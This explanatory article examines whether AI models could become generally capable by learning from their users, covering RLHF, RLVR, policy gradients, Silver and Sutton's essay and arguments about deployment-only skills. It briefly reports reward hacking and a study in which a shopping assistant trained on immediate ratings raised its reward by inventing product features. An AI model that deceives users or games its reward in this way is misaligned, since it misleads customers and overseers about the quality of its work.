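# Reinforcement learning from human interaction as a route to general intelligence

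## How AI models are trained and what general skill means

Reinforcement learning from human interaction is a proposed way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which the people who use a system also teach it. When the system responds to a request, the user might correct the response, ask again, or put the work to use, and that reaction is used to train the system further. Some researchers expect that enough of this training would make AI generally capable, much as practice and correction do for a child or a new employee. Developers instead train most of today's models mainly on recorded text and on exercises that a computer can grade, and they normally finish training before public release.

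The models discussed here are large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce text. Training changes a network's weights, a very large set of numbers. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It generates text by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a score called the reward, and changes so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. RL researchers call the model a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs or actions in a given situation.

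### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token in a document, and training adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody grades the predictions, because the document already contains the correct token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the goal as maximising the sum, over every position t, of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the ones before it.

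Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the largest model in its open *K2-Horizon* family (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including records of AI agents working through tasks. Pretraining relies less on human writing than it used to, though people often describe it as learning from what humanity has written. The K2 team used its own pipelines to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists data generated by other models among the training sources.

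A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning on examples closes much of that gap. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents one such run at Amazon in unusual detail. The team used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, and other AI models had written many of the responses. The model gets credit at this stage for matching the example responses. The team kept users' messages as context but excluded them from the training objective, so this stage makes no direct use of what a user's reply might reveal about the previous answer.

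Fine-tuning can improve a model's skills as well as its conversational style. After fine-tuning but before any RL, the Amazon model beat the official release built on the same pretrained base on two tests of instruction following and two years of a mathematics competition, even though the official release had been through RL. The Amazon model did worse on a test of expert-written science questions.

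In the textbook version of RL from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Many versions also penalise the model being trained for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself.

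*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues with introducing training against a learned reward in 2017. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the ideas behind it further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control. ChatGPT made the method famous. Today, human judgment often enters the training only indirectly. In the Amazon run, an openly available reward model scored every answer the policy gave to 75,815 prompts, with no new human annotation. This stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by another language model, while the mathematics and instruction-following scores that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. Lambert gives a similar example in which two versions of the same model answer one question. The version trained on preferences gives much the same information, but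 at greater length and with more formatting.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Developers like such rewards because they are less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The risk is greater with a learned reward model because a policy can exploit the model's preferences. Chang and colleagues ordered their stages largely by this risk, with mathematics and code first and RLHF last. The K2 team trained five separate experts, in areas such as search and tool use, in environments where a verifier scored the outcome. They then merged the five into one model and fine-tuned it again on examples.

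The textbook order (pretraining, fine-tuning, RLHF) is now only one of several, and RLVR plays a large part in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses RL to train its reasoning models to reason. Anthropic still uses crowd workers to choose between answers, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists information from users among the training data. But in the two training recipes that developers have published in the most detail, no live user judges an answer. The K2 environments use a simulated user where one is needed.

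### The policy-gradient rule

RLHF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from. What happens to the weights afterwards is much the same, and Lambert gives the basic rule in the form that Williams used for his REINFORCE algorithm. In modern notation:

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation (the prompt) and a for the model's answer. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigned to that answer, r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α is a positive number that sets the step size. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

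Suppose a model can give only two answers to "What is 7 × 8?", 56 and 54. Its single weight θ sets the probability of 56 to 1 / (1 + e^−θ). That probability starts at 0.25, so θ starts at about −1.10. A checker gives a reward of 1 for 56 and 0 for 54. The baseline is the average reward, 0.25, and α is 1, far larger than values used in practice. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for the answer 56 and −0.25 for the answer 54.

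If the model answers 56, θ rises by (1 − 0.25) × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the probability of 56 increases from 0.25 to about 0.37. If it answers 54, θ also rises, by (0 − 0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625, because making the wrong answer less likely makes the right one more likely. The probability of 56 then increases only to 0.26.

Without the baseline, the right answer would move θ by 0.75 and the wrong one would not move it. Averaged over many attempts, both versions move θ by 0.1875 per attempt, so the baseline makes individual steps less erratic without changing the direction of learning. The rule also doesn't refer to arithmetic, so if the reward had come from somebody who preferred 54, the same calculation would have pushed the model towards 54.

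Real systems often get the baseline by sampling. In their mathematics and reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 256 prompts at a time and compared each answer with the others in its group. When all 16 earn the same reward, reward minus baseline is zero and that prompt doesn't change the weights. The team therefore removed questions that the model never solved and those it solved more than 80% of the time. A model trained this way improves only on problems it already solves sometimes. The signal is also coarse. Lambert notes that in the simpler versions of the method, every token in an answer receives the same score, so one bad step in a long solution lowers the score of all the good steps.

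### Why a released model stops learning

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change them. New training tends to overwrite old skills, and if every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it whatever they liked. Testing is another reason to keep the weights fixed. Anthropic ran its published evaluations of Claude Opus 5 on the final snapshot of the model unless it specified otherwise, and a model that kept changing would no longer be the one the company had tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made this point about safety tests in particular.

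The model can still adapt within a session through in-context learning, in which the conversation so far affects what it writes next without changing its weights. Models can now use a large amount of text this way; OpenAI's documentation lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for *GPT-6 Astra*. But *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes information in context as part of a state that the frozen model recomputes each time it runs, whereas fine-tuning stores the information in the weights.

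If a user tells a model, "We write the day before the month," the instruction stays in the context and works until the session ends. A product with a memory feature can save the instruction as a note and add it to the context next time, which can make the model appear to have learned it. Training on the correction would instead change the model's weights, making day-first dates more likely even without a note, and for everyone who uses the same weights.

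An AI system can improve on the job by keeping notes, with no change in its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) gave two frozen models an external memory that turned corrections and reports of success or failure into written rules. The models' success rates rose over repeated trials as the memory filled, but stayed flat without it. Each model also did better when it read the rules the other had accumulated. Both researchers work for The Memory Company, so an outside replication would be welcome. The argument about general intelligence concerns learning from human interaction in a stricter sense, which means using what real users say and do in response to a model's outputs to change its weights.

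Researchers are looking for ways to keep updating a model's weights after release. Released models often store each weight in rounded form. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains each weight only within the range that rounds to the same stored value, so the original file stays intact and the operator can subtract the update later. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which an open model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session. The newspaper found no independent replication. Companies do not currently run their products using either method.

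### Two meanings of general skill

"Generally capable" can mean that a system does many kinds of task well or that it learns new kinds of task quickly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) finds both ideas throughout the history of AI, though often in separate definitions, and argues that researchers still mostly measure the first. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, after accounting for what was built into it and how much experience it had.

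A system can have many skills and still learn new ones slowly. Suppose a company trains an office system on a million worked examples for each of five hundred tasks, from payroll to leases, and the system matches a good clerk on all of them. Then the government introduces a new tax form. The clerk reads the guidance, gets a few forms wrong and is competent within a week, but the system needs another million examples. The system is more general than any clerk if generality means breadth of skill, but hardly general if it means speed of learning. Chollet writes that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill. The two rarely differ this much in people, because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning it.

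Both meanings have problems as measures of general skill. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's approach may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. He designed these puzzles, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. They no longer show that current models fail at everything unfamiliar. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, one of the series, but describes the training data only in broad terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model trained on similar puzzles.

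Advocates of learning from users have to show different things depending on which meaning of general skill they choose. Millions of corrections from lawyers, cooks and programmers could make a model better at law, cooking and programming, in the same way that the office system became good at its five hundred tasks. Under the second meaning, the model would also have to need fewer corrections to learn each new profession.

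## The claim that AI can become general by learning from its users

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, predicted that AI agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from what happens when they act. The essay gives users only a modest role, but researchers at Meta and Tencent have built on it in work that trains models on what users say and do. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

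Both men now have a financial stake in the idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion to pursue superintelligence through RL. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning.

### Why human data might not be enough

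Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people has produced remarkably general systems, but they doubt that it can take a system far beyond the people it imitates. They argue that developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They also argue that human data can't include discoveries people haven't made, such as the proof of an unproved theorem.

The supply argument is the weaker one. Developers can generate text, as the K2 team did on a very large scale. Silver and Sutton reply that any fixed recipe for generating data will fall behind as the model improves. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes with synthetic data, a company would first need an expert on echolocation, whereas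 the drone could learn by flying. His interviewer objected that self-driving car companies do much of their training in simulators. Javed answered that engineers keep correcting those simulators against real roads, so real experience still enters the training through the engineers.

The content argument holds no matter how much text is left to train on. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the human reasoning of earlier periods. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and a thousand years ago in terms of God. More training on the same writings would only have made it better at reasoning in those terms. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an agent has to do the same.

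The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks each step. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker accepts any valid proof, even if every mathematician would have thought the approach hopeless.

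AlphaProof did not learn from users, and neither did the other successes that Silver often cites. The abstract of his November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025), calls the transition "inevitable" and lists AlphaZero, AlphaProof and a system that discovered new RL algorithms. These systems are good evidence that AI can learn from consequences a computer can measure, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from people.

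### The four features of the era of experience

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from what they call a *stream* of experience. In an example adapted from theirs, an AI Spanish tutor would work with one student for months or years without starting afresh each session, and could accept a frustrating week of drills for the sake of fluency later.

Its *actions and observations* would extend beyond conversation. It could run programs, operate websites and read sensor data to find things out without asking. Its *rewards* would be grounded, meaning they would come from effects in the world, such as the student's exam results, rather than from an expert's opinion of the lesson plan. It would *plan* using a world model, a learned predictor of the effects of its actions. Before setting another week of verb drills, it could estimate how they would affect the student's marks and her willingness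 to continue.

Silver and Sutton define learning from experience broadly enough to include in-context learning, so an AI tutor with frozen weights could qualify. Sutton has since adopted a stricter definition, which excludes a chatbot's stored memories because the chatbot's weights never change.

### Where users come in

Silver and Sutton accept human interaction as a source of learning, noting that a dog learns entirely from experience and that human interaction is part of that experience. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert judges an agent's action before anyone has seen the consequences. The annotators in RLHF do this. An agent trained on their ratings can't discover a strategy that they underestimate, because each attempt at it receives a low reward.

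Silver and Sutton would have users choose the goal and help to correct it. If a user asks to get fitter, the system might begin with a reward such as:

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each measurement counts. The user's watch sends readings all day, and the agent uses them to learn which advice raises this reward. After a month the user reports that she is exhausted, and the system increases w₁ and reduces w₂. Learning therefore happens at two levels. The lower level improves the agent's advice for a given reward, and the upper level adjusts the reward until the advice satisfies the user. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can direct a great deal of learning this way. But the upper level maximises the user's satisfaction, so if she misjudges what is good for her, the system can settle on a reward that leads to bad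 advice. Silver and Sutton concede that this method can't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, gives users a much larger role, calling interaction with them a "core pillar" of the era of experience. It proposes that models learn from the ways people respond to a model's output, including messages, actions, requests and demonstrations. These responses arise during real tasks, change as people's needs change, and range from detailed corrections to signs of frustration.

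The argument for going from learning by experience to learning from users is that AI systems exist to assist people, so interaction with people is an essential part of their experience. This is a good reason to think users are the best source on what users want, but not much of a reason to think they are a good source of knowledge about chemistry. Jin and colleagues hope that models will learn reasoning skills and social norms through interaction, as well as preferences. Their strongest statement, that future models "must" learn this way, is about continual improvement and serving people with different preferences, which is a weaker claim than one about general intelligence.

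Silver's own picture of learning depends less on other people. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a talk in which Silver showed a video of a baby picking up toys, handling them and putting them down. Unlike users, toys can't explain what the learner did wrong. One version of RLHI, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, uses a reward model to score answers before anybody has acted on them. This looks a lot like the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to leave behind.

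### Judge, teacher and part of the world

Much of this conflict goes away once we ask what the human is doing. Silver and Sutton mention a user who reports whether a cake was tasty. Suppose a model writes two recipes for lemon cake. Recipe A is billed as foolproof and ready in half an hour. Recipe B takes twice as long and includes a warning that the batter will look too thin. A group of home cooks read both and give A 4.5 out of 5 and B 3.5. After baking both, they find cake A raw in the middle and change their ratings to 2 for A and 4 for B.

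If the policy-gradient rule uses the average of each set's two ratings as the baseline, training on the first set multiplies the update for A by +0.5 and the update for B by −0.5, so the model learns to write more recipes like A. Training on the second set multiplies them by −1 and +1, so the model learns to write more recipes like B, even though the same cooks gave both sets of ratings on the same scale.

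The cooks act as *judges* of an output when they read the recipes. Once they have baked and eaten the cakes, they are also *part of the world* in which the recipe succeeds or fails, along with their ovens and their patience. If a cook writes back that the tin was too small for so much batter, she is a *teacher*, because her message tells the model what to change. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes evaluative signals, which only score a response, from instructive ones, which help to correct it.

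Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a small language model as shopping assistants. They trained one on feedback given straight after the conversation and the other on feedback given after the outcome of the purchase. Another language model played the customers and supplied both kinds of feedback. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the two assistants. A participant might need a television with 8K resolution but could learn the details of each set only by asking the assistant.

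Right after deciding whether to buy, participants rated the assistant trained on immediate feedback 3.74 on a five-point scale and the other assistant 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

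Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation. It can therefore raise its reward by inventing a product feature. Basing the rating on an outcome determined separately from the conversation removes this incentive. The study is small, and participants read about their outcomes instead of living with them, but it supports Silver and Sutton's distinction by suggesting that a human rating can be a useful reward if the person knows how things turned out.

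The three roles have different limits. A model trained by judges can't get far past what they recognise as good. Teachers can pass on only what they know, although a model taught by thousands of them could end up knowing more than any one of them. Feedback from the world isn't limited by what people know or recognise, but it is often slow and rarely shows the cause of a result. A raw cake, for example, could result from a bad recipe or a cold oven.

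How much weight a user's report deserves also depends on the subject. An eater's opinion can settle whether a cake tastes good, but not whether it is safe for somebody with a nut allergy. Grounding a reward in consequences also doesn't guarantee that it tracks competence. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes likes, visits and profit, and a recipe site can do well on all of these even if its recipes make mediocre cakes.

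Dong and colleagues train a code-completion model on the code that programmers leave in place after editing or replacing its suggestions. They describe these programmers as accountable stakeholders, who correct the code because they are responsible for the result. The corrected code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, and it combines teaching with some contact with the world. However, the system normally treats the code as final once the programmer moves to another file or changes the lines around it, which can be long before a bug appears. The team therefore overstates the case by calling this code "irrefutable ground truth". Their main result, a rise from 25.7% to 35.7% in the share of suggestions that programmers accept, also measures a judgement that programmers make when they read a suggestion.

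Silver and Sutton's objection therefore applies to users who judge a response, and much less to users who report what happened when they used it. Ordinary conversations contain both kinds of feedback, and a program that detects only whether users are satisfied has trouble distinguishing "thanks, that looks great" from "thanks, that worked great".

### The argument in five premises

With the roles separated, the case for reaching general skill by learning from users can be put as five premises:

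1. Some of the competence that a generally capable system needs depends on information that appears only in use.
2. Users' behaviour carries this information in a form that training can exploit.
3. Training on it makes the model more competent and not merely better liked.
4. The model learns enough from each interaction, and the learning lasts.
5. The lessons transfer widely, to tasks other than the ones that taught them.

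Sutton defends the first premise by arguing that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains other minds. He told his interviewers that he cared what they were thinking and that he could not learn this from synthetic data. The word "only" makes the premise hard to defend, because recorded conversations, paid testers or a good simulation might supply the same information. The better shopping assistant, for example, learned from simulated outcomes without any real customers. That was an easy case, though, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation.

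Some information that appears in use is also too risky to learn by trial and error. Harris reports an example from the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, whose colleagues steer the proton beam at CERN. An RL system could in principle learn the job, but one mistake would melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that RL should be used where mistakes are small.

On the second premise, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that a model improved at following instructions after training on raw conversations, without ratings or a reward model, so at least some of the information in them is usable. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points to a problem with treating every reply as a lesson. One message may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. If a cook writes "too sweet, and please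 use grams", she probably wants grams in all her recipes but may want less sugar only in this cake.

The third premise can fail even when the second holds. In the shopping study, training on immediate feedback worked in that simulated customers became steadily more satisfied, but the quality of their purchases declined. The judge problem mostly affects this premise, and learning from outcomes reduces the problem without removing it.

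New training tends to overwrite old skills, which is the obstacle to the fourth premise. Javed explains that companies get around this by pooling data from many users before each update, which makes it hard for one person to teach the model something specific. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have not yet built the full cure, and Javed doubts that it would work without training new models from scratch.

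The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, an article on Silver and Sutton's essay, describes generalisation as perhaps the biggest challenge for RL outside areas such as board games and some mathematics. Generalisation is the fifth premise, and weaker results can be mistaken for support. The code-completion model also improved for programmers outside Tencent, but this is transfer between people who do the same kind of work. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that improved at text games through their own play while keeping their performance elsewhere. Keeping old skills is valuable, but it doesn't show that what the models learned from the games transferred to other tasks.

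### Helpful, necessary or sufficient

People who agree that AI should learn from its users may mean that this helps, that general skill is impossible without it, or that it would be enough to make a pretrained model generally capable. These three claims need different premises.

| Premise | Helpful | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information appears only in use | Not needed | Needed, in a strict form | Not needed |
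| 2. Users' behaviour carries it | Needed for some of it | Not needed | Needed for everything the model lacks |
| 3. Competence improves, not only approval | Needed on balance | Not needed | Needed for every essential skill |
| 4. Learning is efficient and lasts | Needed enough to repay the cost | Not needed | Needed throughout |
| 5. Lessons transfer widely | Some transfer, or very broad coverage | Not needed | Needed, especially for learning new tasks quickly |

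The claim that learning from users helps AI become general does not need the first premise, because users may be an easy source of information that also exists elsewhere. It does need weaker forms of the other four. Very broad coverage can replace the fifth premise if general skill means breadth, but not if it means speed of learning.

The claim that learning from users is necessary for general intelligence depends almost entirely on a strict form of the first premise. General skill must require information from users, no other source can be able to provide it, and notes in the model's context must be no substitute for changing its weights. The other premises determine whether the route works, which is a separate question because the missing information could exist and still be impossible to extract.

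Advocates often defend the broader claim that models will stay limited until they learn continuously. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, holds this view. Sutton holds it too. Both could be right even if the essential experience came from laboratories, robots and proof checkers, without any users.

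Sufficiency is the most demanding requirement, because the last four premises have to hold for everything a pretrained model still lacks, including things that users don't know and never ask about. The best support for it is a hypothesis that Silver and Sutton mention cautiously, that a single reward "may be sufficient" to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex environment. Users are certainly a complex environment, since a system rewarded for how their projects turn out would need tact and some knowledge of law and chemistry. But the hypothesis assumes that the system optimises its reward very effectively, which is hard when users give little feedback. Someone who tries one recipe and never comes back provides at most a single rating.

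## Whether some skills can be learned only in deployment

The claim that AI has to learn from its users depends on the first premise, that a generally capable system needs some information that appears only in use. Tom Reed defended a version of this premise in a May 2026 essay, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, did so in another that June. Both think there are many skills that AI companies can't teach inside a data centre. Progress on those skills would have to come from deployment, in which people use a released model for their own purposes.

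### Tasks that a computer can check but not repeat

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel considers why models were improving much more slowly at computer use, meaning the operation of websites and office programs, than at coding and mathematics. This was puzzling because the results of computer use are easy to check, such as whether the right item arrived. Patel mentions some ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, and one that he thinks people underrate, which is that current RL needs tasks to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if the system can attempt it many times in parallel, from the same starting point, in copies of the world that always respond in the same way.

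Software repair meets this condition. A developer can take a program with a missing feature, give identical copies to a thousand agents and test each result. But a thousand agents can't practise paying for the same item on Amazon, because the company would detect the bots and block them. A court case, a new business or an election is even harder to practise on, because nobody can run it again with one decision changed, and the result may take months or years to arrive.

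Policy-gradient learning needs repetition because a single result doesn't show which decisions helped. Chang and colleagues could compare many attempts at the same prompt, but a campaign produces only one result. If a campaign involves 200 decisions and ends in a win, the policy-gradient rule makes all 200 more likely, including the mistakes. Suppose one of the decisions, to give an early speech on farm prices, raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Over n campaigns with the speech and n without it, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about √(0.5/n). The effect is twice this error only when n reaches 5,000, so the comparison takes 10,000 campaigns. A fast simulator could run that many in an afternoon, but a country would need tens of thousands of years to hold them.

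Patel had raised part of this problem with Sutton in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, with the example of a founder who waits ten years to sell a company. Sutton answered that an agent can learn a value function, a running prediction of the final outcome. Taking an opponent's piece raises a chess player's expectation of winning, and that rise rewards the move immediately. In the same way, an endorsement that lifts a candidate's estimated chances can reward the work behind it months before the vote. This deals with much of the delay, but it doesn't give the agent a second attempt, and the agent still has to learn from somewhere how much an endorsement is worth.

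Patel concludes that a model will need to learn far more from each attempt than current training allows. He still thinks today's training is useful, because it produces agents competent enough to start collecting real experience.

### Practice that nobody has recorded

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems that automate AI research would only look superhuman at everything else. Reed is responding to the many people who expect such systems to become superhuman at everything else soon afterwards, with little help from the outside world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

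Reed begins by claiming that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Models are very uneven, and he thinks this is because they become good at whatever they have practised. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, which describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. If training produced general ability, developers would have less need to add skills one at a time.

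Reed then argues that for most work, the practice data do not exist. The internet contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate or run a company, but few records of anyone doing it from beginning to end. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. He asks how well models would write code if the internet had never existed, and suggests that most other occupations are in that position now.

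Reed therefore argues that better sample efficiency won't help, since a learner that needs only a thousandth of the data still learns nothing if it has no data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a learner with no data on a task may still have relevant data from other tasks. People who win their first election, for example, draw on other experience and learn during the campaign. Reed also concedes that RL may generalise better than he thinks.

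Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing practice, partly because an isolated system couldn't tell whether its practice was working. Even in software, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A system trained against the grader could keep raising its score without writing more code that maintainers would accept.

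Reed calls the other reason a Hayekian point. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't replace a market, because the knowledge a market uses is scattered among millions of people. Reed adds that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people act. If a bakery is choosing between a sour rye loaf and a sweet one, its customers may not know which they will keep buying, or how much extra they would pay for it, until both are on the shelf. A simulated customer can only apply a preference that somebody has written down or a model has guessed. Reed therefore concludes that for most skills outside coding, the data will come only from deployment across the economy.

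Reed admits that he is not entirely sure he understands the Hayekian point well. It shows that the bakery has to learn something from its market, but not that the bakery's adviser must already have trained on that market. A consultant who has never sold bread might suggest baking both loaves for two weeks and counting the sales. An AI system could perhaps learn to suggest such tests by training on thousands of invented markets, even if none of them accurately modelled a real one.

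### A world too big to prepare for

Sutton and Javed's argument about the complexity of the world is a more general reason to doubt that an agent can finish training before it is deployed. Javed presented it as the "big world hypothesis" in a talk summarised by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. The hypothesis is that for many problems the agent is too small to represent the best possible policy. It must use an approximation instead, and one that works well in one part of the world may work poorly elsewhere.

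On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton applied the hypothesis to employment. He argued that people become useful in a job by learning about their own small part of the world, including their particular colleagues and what those colleagues like, and that nobody could have taught them all of this in advance.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a large enough computer would eventually solve the problem. It treats the agent as a program running inside the same formal computer as its environment, so the agent is only part of that computer, however much capacity it has. The paper proves that such an agent is equivalent to one that partly observes an environment with infinitely many possible states. It proposes judging the agent by its ability to keep adapting its behaviour as it learns new predictions.

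Even if some skills can be learned only in deployment, they may not have to be stored in a model's weights. Suppose workplaces differ in 100 ways, each with two possibilities, such as whether invoices go to the client or to head office. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible workplaces, roughly a million trillion trillion, and no training programme could cover them all. But a new employee works in only one of them and needs just 100 answers. A model that had learned to ask good questions could keep those answers in its context.

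Real jobs also require knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to calm a particular client. Patel compares an AI that relies on notes to a series of saxophone students who each pick up the instrument once, then leave written advice for the next beginner. The comparison fits physical skills and probably some kinds of judgement, but it fits tasks like handling invoices less well. The big world hypothesis is therefore a good argument that a system must keep learning on the job, but only some of that learning clearly requires changing the weights.

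The hypothesis also leaves room for simulation. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) considers a small agent in a big world, where it must choose what to take in, keep and discard. The paper calls for better simulated environments for developing learning algorithms, because existing ones change in unnatural ways. This is relevant to Reed's doubt that an isolated laboratory could invent a good method of continual learning without real problems to test it on. A simulator can't contain everything an agent will need to know, but it may help researchers identify which agents are good at finding things out.

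### Clones, simulated users and bought experience

Patel gives a generous account of the bet AI companies are making. If a model practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, it might learn how to approach an unfamiliar problem, recover from its mistakes and pick up new information within a session. Training would still be extremely inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. A model with a large enough context window could hold those six months of work in context without ever updating its weights.

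Patel doubts that this will be enough, but his evidence is thin. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model may get worse if a company trains it on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He leaves open how far RLVR transfers more generally.

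Cloned software addresses the problem with Amazon, because a developer can build a copy of a shop, let agents place as many orders as they like, and reset the stock afterwards. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for practising web browsing or financial modelling in Excel. Making accurate clones takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects coding models to take over the job, which would also give them good coding practice. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has encountered the argument that poor environments have held RL back, but doubts that good ones would produce a sudden big jump.

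A clone of the messaging program Slack also reproduces the interface but not the colleagues who would use it. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues, much as Javed did about driving simulators, that an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules of chess are fixed and both players see the whole board.

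Researchers increasingly use other language models to simulate people's responses. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight practice environments, most with a simulated user. In one, the agent asks about a traveller's preferences, searches the options and recommends a booking. In others, it guesses what the user is thinking of or tries to change the user's opinion. A language model writes the user's replies, while fixed rules track progress and set the reward, so the team could reset the tasks and score them consistently.

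The researchers fine-tuned small open models on conversations generated by GPT-4o, then trained them with RL in five of the environments and kept three for testing. The best version of the smaller model, with about 4 billion weights, raised its average score from 0.29 to 0.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time, scored 0.47. An open model about eight times as large scored only 0.31 without the training.

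Most of this gain came from one place. The travel environment contains almost half of the test tasks, and the model's score there rose from 0.14 to 0.51, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement in the average. Results in the three environments without training were more modest:

| Environment kept for testing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing what the user is thinking of | 0.49 | 0.61 |
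| Clarifying vague requests | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Answering questions with a search tool | 0.856 | 0.864 |

The change in the last row amounts to one more correct answer out of 125. Practice with simulated users clearly taught the model the tasks it practised, but there is much less evidence here that it learned a general skill in dealing with people.

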